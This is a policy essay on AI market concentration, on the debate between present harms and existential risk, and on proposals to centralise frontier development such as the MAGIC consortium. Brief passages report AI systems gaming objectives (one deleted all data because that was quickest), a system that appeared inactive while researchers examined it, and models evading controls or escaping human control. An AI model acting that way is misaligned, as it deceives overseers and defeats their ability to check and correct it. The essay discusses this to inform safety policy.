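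Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Estimates for AI models fall on both sides of that line:

- Akimitsu gets about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, from usage in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers reach many companies' models. The largest provider had 19%.
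- Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gets 2,086 for early 2026, equivalent to about five equal firms. The figure was 4,558 three years earlier, and OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% in between. Du calls the new level moderate, but by a threshold of 2,500 that US agencies have since lowered to 1,800.

OpenRouter's customers can switch easily, so its figures probably make the market look more open than it is for most buyers. Large companies concentrate their spending more on a few suppliers. In a survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI received about 56% of their companies' spending on models. The Decoder reads the survey as evidence of an emerging oligopoly and notes that a16z invests in OpenAI. But the leader can change quickly. By August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion and Anthropic's was reportedly $65 billion, according to *An update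 on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

This churn supports the White House's view. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, said that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He pointed to at least five frontier laboratories whose models keep overtaking one another. That is a fair description of the laboratories, but not of their suppliers. Akimitsu's figures show concentration rising sharply from models towards hardware:

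| Part of the supply chain | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services of all kinds | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 | 1.4 at most |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
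| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The cloud figure covers every kind of customer and understates concentration in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies invested $230 billion of capital in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. The leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. That leaves room for newcomers, but they would mostly have to rent computing power from the same owners.

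Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows how close these ties are. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, and Google holds at least 6.6%. In the filing, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

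### What concentration does to people

A business that has fitted its data, security checks and staff training to one supplier finds it expensive to switch. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) adds that a customer choosing among several models may still depend on one cloud company to run them all. Gail Slater, the former US antitrust official, warns in an essay quoted by Bologa that such a company can favour its own AI with lower prices or better access to computing power.

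Opinions differ on how serious this dependence is. In the Financial Express article *AI partnerships raise risks for startups*, the analyst Gaurav Parab says that Indian start-ups increasingly rely on a few platforms that control both models and computing power. But Deepak Dhanak, co-founder of the coding platform Rocket, says that a start-up able to move between clouds can use competition between them to negotiate a better price. He thinks firms that add little to someone else's model are at greater risk.

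Evidence on prices suggests that competition helps customers, though unevenly. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to its o1 reasoning model. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model for 55 cents. Du concludes that the high price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price, but customers gained from its arrival either way. Du also finds that prices for the cheapest class of model halved about every 13 months, while flagship prices did not fall steadily. That fits Vipra and Korinek's forecast that competition would be strong behind the frontier and weaker at the frontier itself.

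*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy in which cheap AI lowers the real wages of the workers it displaces, and a supplier with market power can then harm the same workers again by raising the price of AI. In the model, fees for each use raise the costs of businesses that rely on AI, and fees for access keep some businesses out of the market. If a regulator caps only one kind of fee, the supplier shifts its profit to the other. Athey and Scott Morton find that regulating both, together with policies that help displaced workers find other work, can raise a country's welfare.

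Some economists recommend taxing AI to protect jobs. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) object that this advice overlooks that suppliers with market power can already keep prices high. They conclude that a socially minded AI company with market power should charge close to its costs, except perhaps in the very short run, when a higher price gives the labour market time to adjust.

Writers, artists and publishers also have little bargaining power because, according to the Open Markets Institute, AI companies often train on their work without permission, payment or credit. The institute wants companies to ask permission first.

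Concentration can also spread one model's mistakes across a whole society. Suppose ten employers use ten different screening programs, and each program independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a particular qualified applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same program in the same way, the chance is one in ten. Real programs often learn from similar data, so the gap would be smaller, but an applicant who meets the same error everywhere has nowhere else to apply. Mobley accuses Workday of this kind of harm. Vipra and Korinek list such repeated errors as a risk but don't measure how common they are. However, the developer of a shared model can correct a known fault for everyone at once.

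Large firms can also influence the rules that apply to them. Vipra and Korinek warn that dominant developers may lobby for rules that keep rivals out. They say this can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. They offer this as a forecast rather than a finding.

Past decisions by cloud companies illustrate the accountability problem. The Open Markets Institute recalls that Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks under pressure from a US senator, and years later suspended the right-wing social network Parler after the attack on the Capitol. Many people would defend one or both decisions, but the institute objects that a private company made them and that a banned organisation has few other places to go. Some AI executives are uneasy too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had concentrated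 in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

More competition doesn't fix every present harm. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that when companies profit from watching and manipulating people, more rivals can mean more surveillance and manipulation. The evidence that AI increases market power in the wider economy is mixed. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. For generative AI, it identifies both openings for small firms and advantages for strong ones.

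### When competition makes products safer

Competition may make some AI products safer, and Tsoy's supply-chain model shows how. For example, a provider might sell a language model to travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add before the agencies compete for customers.

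An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from its rivals. The agency counts this as a gain, but for the industry as a whole it only moves profit from one firm to another. In Tsoy's equations, competition therefore multiplies the value that an agency places on lower costs by

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

compared with what would be best for the industry's profit. Here m is the number of agencies and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the similarity of their products. The amount of safety training that an agency aims for, including the useful part of what the provider has already done, grows with this value raised to the power 1/(1 + β), where β (beta) describes how quickly more training reduces accidents. With γ at 0.5 and β at 1, two agencies aim for about 15% more than would maximise the industry's profit, and five aim for about 53% more.

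Adding agencies doesn't always increase safety, because each agency earns less in a crowded market and has less to gain from cutting its costs. In the same example, each of five agencies aims for about 17% less safety training than each of two.

The provider, by contrast, invests more as the number of agencies grows, because one improvement to the shared model benefits them all, though it may still invest too little. With enough agencies, the provider can invest so much that the agencies add nothing of their own. Total investment can therefore fall as the first few competing agencies arrive and rise once there are many.

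These results are compatible with the race models. A travel agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes and may lose customers to a safer rival, so caution can win it business. A frontier developer's caution, however, helps its rivals pull ahead. Both arguments could apply to a market with few frontier developers and many competing businesses that use their models. Tsoy's main model has only one provider and excludes catastrophic risk, so it doesn't support having more frontier developers.

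Competition also works best against harms that customers notice or regulators punish. An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant may never find out, and the applicant isn't its customer. Competition gives that employer little reason to pay for a fairer program, so applicants would still have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

### Anti-monopoly remedies

The Open Markets Institute wants authorities to block harmful mergers and partnerships, and to make dominant companies sell businesses that create serious conflicts of interest, especially cloud computing. Separating cloud computing from AI development would remove a cloud company's incentive to favour its own models. Sharma would also make cloud companies give up their stakes in AI developers.

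Other remedies make it easier to switch suppliers or compete without changing ownership. Interoperability rules would require different companies' systems to work together, and data portability would let customers take their data to a new supplier. The institute would also regulate cloud computing as a public utility, with fair prices and equal access. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models how AI providers can shut out rivals that depend on them, points to a similar proposal to treat large AI models as common carriers. Common carriers, which traditionally included railways, must serve everyone on equal terms.

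The institute's final remedy against the cloud companies is public computing capacity, such as government supercomputers that start-ups and universities can afford to use. One argument for it is that few firms control the hardware. In a 2023 study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West wrote that one or a few firms monopolise key points in the supply of computing power.

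Most of these remedies wouldn't add a frontier developer. Interoperability and equal access mainly help businesses that use models, and selling off a cloud division changes who owns the computers. Public computing capacity could bring in new developers if it were large enough, but a programme for universities and small firms would be tiny compared with the $230 billion that five companies invested in one quarter.

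Existing law has gaps. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million in EU sales. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would normally escape review, because Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, according to Bologa. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. They fear that Nvidia could steer open AI development towards its own chips, which would leave Europe dependent on one chipmaker even if it no longer depended on a few models.

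Akimitsu doubts that antitrust law can reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because they are abroad or controlled by foreign states. China, for example, produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in chips. Akimitsu recommends export controls and support for domestic industry rather than antitrust action. The argument is persuasive for minerals but less so for AI chips, because Nvidia, the dominant designer, is American, and the Justice Department is already examining its purchase of Hugging Face.

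A deeper objection is that scale will concentrate AI regardless of the law. If a frontier model costs tens of billions of dollars and the largest producer always has the lowest costs, breaking up the leader may only start another contest that ends with one winner. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* treats monopoly as a property of the technology as well as a result of bad conduct. But it recommends taxing data or making firms share it, which would weaken the leader's advantage. Vipra and Korinek would regulate the most advanced developers rather like electricity companies, requiring reasonable prices, equal access, and standards for safety and non-discrimination. The argument from scale is therefore a reason to doubt break-ups and to regulate the remaining firms more closely.

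Scale has also not produced a monopoly so far. Du's index more than halved in three years while the cost of training rose. Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* argues that models behind the frontier are becoming good enough for many products, which makes it harder for the leaders to charge more. A financial crash could reverse the trend. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant firms could then absorb weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

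*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the outcome as open and describes four possible markets, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Frontier laboratories earn the profits that investors expect in only one of the four, where models stay distinct and very expensive to build. Chip and computing companies do well in all four. Gahntz therefore favours measures that would help in most or all of these markets, including interoperability, lower costs for switching cloud providers, government purchasing that supports alternatives, and conditions on public spending on AI.

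## The case that the two aims support each other

The arguments for having few AI developers and for having many both assume that progress on one aim may come at the expense of the other. Three American law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that such conflicts are the exception, and that concern about each kind of AI harm usually strengthens the case for regulating the other. They fear that legislators will do little about either kind of harm if the people calling for regulation can't agree on why AI is dangerous.

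This view combines three claims: both kinds of harm have the same causes, present harms can build up into an existential catastrophe, and the same laws can reduce both. The claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true without the others.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two camps years before the public quarrel of 2023. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a different division between "intellectualists", who develop AI for intellectual reasons, and "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Someone worried about biased software and someone worried about superintelligence would then be on the same side. Baum wanted societalists to change the norms of AI researchers, support technical work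 that makes both present and future systems safer, and back policies that address both. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate choices. A researcher can study current AI or much more advanced systems, immediate effects or distant ones, well-understood problems or speculative ones, and harms of every size or only the largest. For example, today's hiring software might entrench inequality for generations. Anyone who sorts problems into only two groups could easily overlook such a distant effect of current AI.

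The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI any time soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on when it would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. Clearer terms would expose that disagreement, but a government would still have to decide how to divide a limited budget.

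### Shared causes

Tokson and colleagues mention Amazon's hiring algorithm, which favoured men because it learned from records in which the company had mostly hired men. They also describe a system that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all because that was quickest. Both systems did well on the measure they were given without doing what people wanted. The argument about loss of control starts from the fact that a far more capable system with the same kind of fault could do far more damage.

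Opacity is another cause that present harms and existential risk share. When nobody can explain why a program behaves as it does, an applicant it rejects will struggle to prove discrimination, and a developer can't be sure that it will behave as well outside a safety test as it did during one. Tokson and colleagues cite a system that learned to appear inactive when researchers were examining it. Methods developed for one problem can help with the other. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that work on making models understandable began with social risks and has led to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts do.

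Weak accountability and commercial pressure make each other worse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts who should deal with 24 AI risks and who would suffer from them. For nearly all the risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. The companies with the most responsibility for precautions also face competitive pressure to skimp on them, whether the danger is a scam or a biological weapon.

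Some critics take the idea of shared causes further and argue that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation. They say that if governments and companies corrected those failings to protect people whom AI harms today, they would also prevent the catastrophe, and there would be little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reject the last step. Researchers may have to study catastrophes to find out which failings matter most. And if critics count every possible cause of disaster as a human failing, their argument becomes true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

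Even if present harms and existential risk share a cause, the same policy may not reduce both. For example, a company could remove all bias from its training data without learning whether its model would resist being switched off.

### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, consider how AI could raise existential risk without becoming as capable as people. They use Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself but makes some other catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A common example is a war between great powers, which could lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

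Suppose, for illustration, that such a war has a 20% chance of happening this century and a 5% chance of causing permanent collapse if it does. War then contributes one percentage point of existential risk. If AI-generated propaganda raised the chance of war to 30%, it would add another half a point, even if an ordinary chatbot wrote the propaganda.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways present AI could raise existential risk by shifting the balance of power. Fear that China will overtake the United States in AI may hinder cooperation between the two countries, discourage safety precautions and push money into autonomous weapons. Facial recognition and predictive policing give governments more power over their citizens, which could contribute to a permanent dystopia, which Ord's definition counts as an existential catastrophe.

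Companies can also become hard for governments to control. When Australia proposed in February 2021 that platforms should pay for the news they carry, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The two sides eventually reached an agreement. A government that struggles to make companies pay for news might also struggle to enforce safety rules.

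These are hypotheses, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much risk any of them adds. They also largely set aside the ways AI could help people deal with other dangers, so their paper can't show whether current AI raises existential risk overall.

Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" catastrophe that grows mainly out of social harms. Many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The disruptions start in many AI systems instead of one and spread through particular sectors, and damage in one sector makes damage in others worse. In the usual "decisive" account, one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival, ends humanity or ruins its prospects.

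The paper's main example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into household devices, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out among people who no longer trust the news. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

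Most of these steps are plausible, but the last one, permanent collapse, is the hardest to establish. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but because the world economy recovered, the pandemic isn't evidence that a worldwide collapse would be irreversible.

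Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and suggests testing the hypothesis with computer simulations, but the paper doesn't run any or estimate how much damage society could absorb before collapsing.

The example also doesn't show that every present harm is an existential risk, as Kasirzadeh acknowledges. Insecure networks and distrust of the news cause much of the damage in the 2040 scenario. Discriminatory profiling also appears, but the collapse could probably happen without it. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore a stronger argument for cybersecurity and reliable information than for action against biased hiring. The case for protecting job applicants still depends mainly on fairness to them.

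The hypothesis may appeal to people who doubt the usual account of an AI takeover, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically re-examines that account. A reader could reject every step of the account and still worry about accumulating harms.

### Shared instruments

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, could serve both aims. Tokson and colleagues point out that testers who look for toxic output can also learn how easily people can manipulate the model, what dangerous information it contains and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Government screening before release could catch harmful systems now and more dangerous ones later. Liability for harms such as self-driving car crashes gives companies a reason to test models carefully in each new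 setting. Once such laws exist, legislators can amend them as AI changes instead of starting from nothing.

Audits and incident reports could also serve both aims. A single office could receive reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm and reports of models evading their controls. Saeri and colleagues add that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once.

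Combining the aims may also win more political support. Tokson and colleagues think that fear of catastrophe could attract support from people who don't normally worry about discrimination or privacy. Conversely, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms. The two camps may not need to agree on their reasons for supporting a policy, an idea that *Bridging the gap* develops.

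However, it is easy to overstate the savings from using one instrument for both aims. Testing a model for racist answers, for example, reveals little about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Contrary to Tokson and colleagues, many critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

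Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

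The second premise is that, if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion is that it does.

Each of the four parts of the first premise contains two empirical claims, that something is happening and that talk of extinction caused it. The second premise is also largely empirical. It assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, but a frightening prediction might instead make people more worried about AI in general.

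Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of causation. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Technology executives have a lot of influence, but so have executives in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down danger. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.

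A few examples can't show how often companies prefer to talk about the future. Swoboda and colleagues accept that abstract discussion of future systems could distract people somewhat, especially if a company uses it to play down current harm.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend evaluating a risk separately from the politics around it. A company might use fear of extinction to win lighter regulation even if the danger were real, and a sincere warning could still divert money from present harms.

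### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential threats makes people less concerned about present ones. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans.

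Each experiment had three main treatment groups, whose members read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, one about immediate dangers and one about the benefits of AI. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ only in topic. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of each harm within ten years and its impact if it happened, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

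The table gives the average effect of the existential-threat headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
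| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted for this. The asterisks mark effects that remained significant after the adjustment.

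The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. The best evidence for the critics is a 0.42-point drop in that concern in Study 2, which just missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051) and didn't recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

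Hoes had no obvious wish to defend talk of extinction. She contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings, and the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that any bias would have favoured the opposite result.

The experiments have limits. Reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage. The control group read nothing, so some of the added concern might have come from simply reading news about AI. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, whereas a legislator with time for one more bill, or a foundation with money for one more grant, has to choose which harm to address.

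### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

Legislators have continued to act on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also point to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California passed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025, but it was one of many state AI laws that year.

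European politicians also talked about extinction without centring their legislation on it. Ursula von der Leyen raised the risk in her 2023 State of the Union address, but the EU's AI Act doesn't mention it, according to CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The paper also objects that wealthy parties in the global North may overlook people elsewhere who are already suffering, and cites misinformation in Kenya as an immediate danger.

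The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 is better evidence for the critics, because it emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues compare it to climate summits, which focus on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution for other occasions. The comparison is only partly convincing, since AI scams and deepfakes cross borders too.

Arguments about existential risk have influenced some funders. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how an earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, to make AI risk a priority. But funding for AI risk didn't necessarily come at the expense of groups working on present harms. In August 2023, less than three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave one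 such group, the Algorithmic Justice League, a grant of $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years.

Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or rose as fears of extinction spread. But present harms might have received even more money and attention if nobody had warned of extinction, and the data on grants and searches can't rule that out.

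The evidence on newsrooms is weaker. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their statement that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes, but this doesn't show which stories editors left out to make room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The paper concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open the effects on agendas, funding and regulators.

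The claim that talk of extinction has crowded out action on present harms therefore has little support, though particular summits, grants and months of staff time probably did go to existential risk when they could have gone to something else.

### How experts ranked the risks

Anyone dividing a budget among AI risks needs to compare them. Saeri and colleagues attempted this with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of its 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

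Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

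These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
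| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that the order means little. It matters more that the table includes false information and concentrated power alongside weapons and dangerous capabilities. Even with pragmatic safeguards, five risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Three of them are in the table. The other two are environmental harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment, both familiar from debates about present harm.

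These probabilities are not estimates of existential risk, since humanity would survive a $100 billion disaster. Saeri and colleagues mention an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

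The experts didn't agree on what to worry about most. When each chose three top concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Concentrated power came next with 23.5%, then large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each received 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by how many experts chose it but twentieth by severity.

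Experts agreed more about who is most vulnerable. Where their typical rating for a group facing a particular risk was "extremely vulnerable", their answers met the study's test for consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". On severity, they differed most over the probability of catastrophe, especially from misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power, which have few historical precedents. Experts who disagree this much about the worst outcomes could easily support the same safety test but want different budgets.

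### Where the conflict remains

Commercial pressure contributes to both kinds of harm, but this doesn't settle how many developers there should be. The Delphi panel rated an AI race and concentrated power almost equally severe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which remedies would work or what side effects they might have, so a competition authority can't tell from the scores whether to allow a merger.

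There is also a direct conflict over open release. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws against immediate harms might deter open-source development, which they count as an advantage because such development is hard to regulate. Gail Slater, a former US antitrust official, welcomed open models as a help to start-ups, so she would see the same effect as a disadvantage. Both sides could support the same rules on testing and liability and still disagree about whether a developer may publish its model's weights.

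Kasirzadeh's recommendations contain a similar tension. Decisive risks call for centralised control, with international monitoring and strict rules for developers, much like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that watch different sectors and share what they learn. Kasirzadeh proposes combining the two in a tiered system. This system could work well for oversight, since health and financial regulators can watch their own sectors while an international body watches the most advanced developers. But governments would still have to decide how many such developers to allow.

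## Whether concentrated development lowers or raises catastrophic risk

Even a government that cared only about existential risk might not want fewer AI developers. The race models measure the chance of disaster while developers are building the technology. They don't cover a permanent seizure of power, which also counts as an existential catastrophe under the broader definition and could be easier if fewer developers were building AI.

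Another argument for concentration, besides the one about racing, is that spies would have fewer places to steal AI models from and inspectors would have fewer places to watch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which compares AI to nuclear weapons, recommends keeping AI chips, sensitive research and model weights away from rogue actors. Most AI computing power is in large data centres, which makes it easier to guard.

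Concentrating development might also lower risk because each project that builds very capable AI could produce a system that escapes human control. If each project independently had a 10% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one such system would be 10% with one project, 27% with three and 41% with five. Real projects use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the true difference is probably smaller.

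### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose concentrating advanced AI development in a single institution, MAGIC. A treaty would create it and ban everyone else from training advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies refuse any training job above a set size and would check one another's enforcement. Later they would track AI chips and block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

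The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) per training run. Miotti (2025) keeps that figure in *Taking control* and describes it as around the size of ChatGPT. Developers have since trained many larger models, so a treaty with this limit would also have to specify what happens to them.

MAGIC would work in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, with strict background checks on its scientists. It would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. With no legal rival, it could wait years for a breakthrough. Miotti adds an emergency system, practised in regular drills, through which officials would detect a danger, alert one another and halt training or withdraw a model.

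Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating development has drawbacks. Many independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. A network of up to nine laboratories would restore some variety but would be harder to secure. Openness to all countries also conflicts with secrecy, so they suggest that many countries join the ban while fewer take part in the most advanced research. Even safety research could be dangerous to publish. For example, a method that made small models more capable might also make the largest existing models much more capable.

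"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC): A Proposal for International Coordination on AI" does not address whether countries would agree to its plan. That is a large omission, because the safety benefits depend on nearly every capable country joining. If China or the United States stayed out, MAGIC would become one more developer competing to build advanced AI.

Supporters also see the consortium as a way to spread power. Miotti objects to a few private companies deciding whether and how to build such systems, and wants governments to decide together. MAGIC would therefore concentrate development but share political control among member states. Control would stay shared only if those states could stop the consortium's staff, or its most powerful member, from using the technology against the rest.

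### One project for the West

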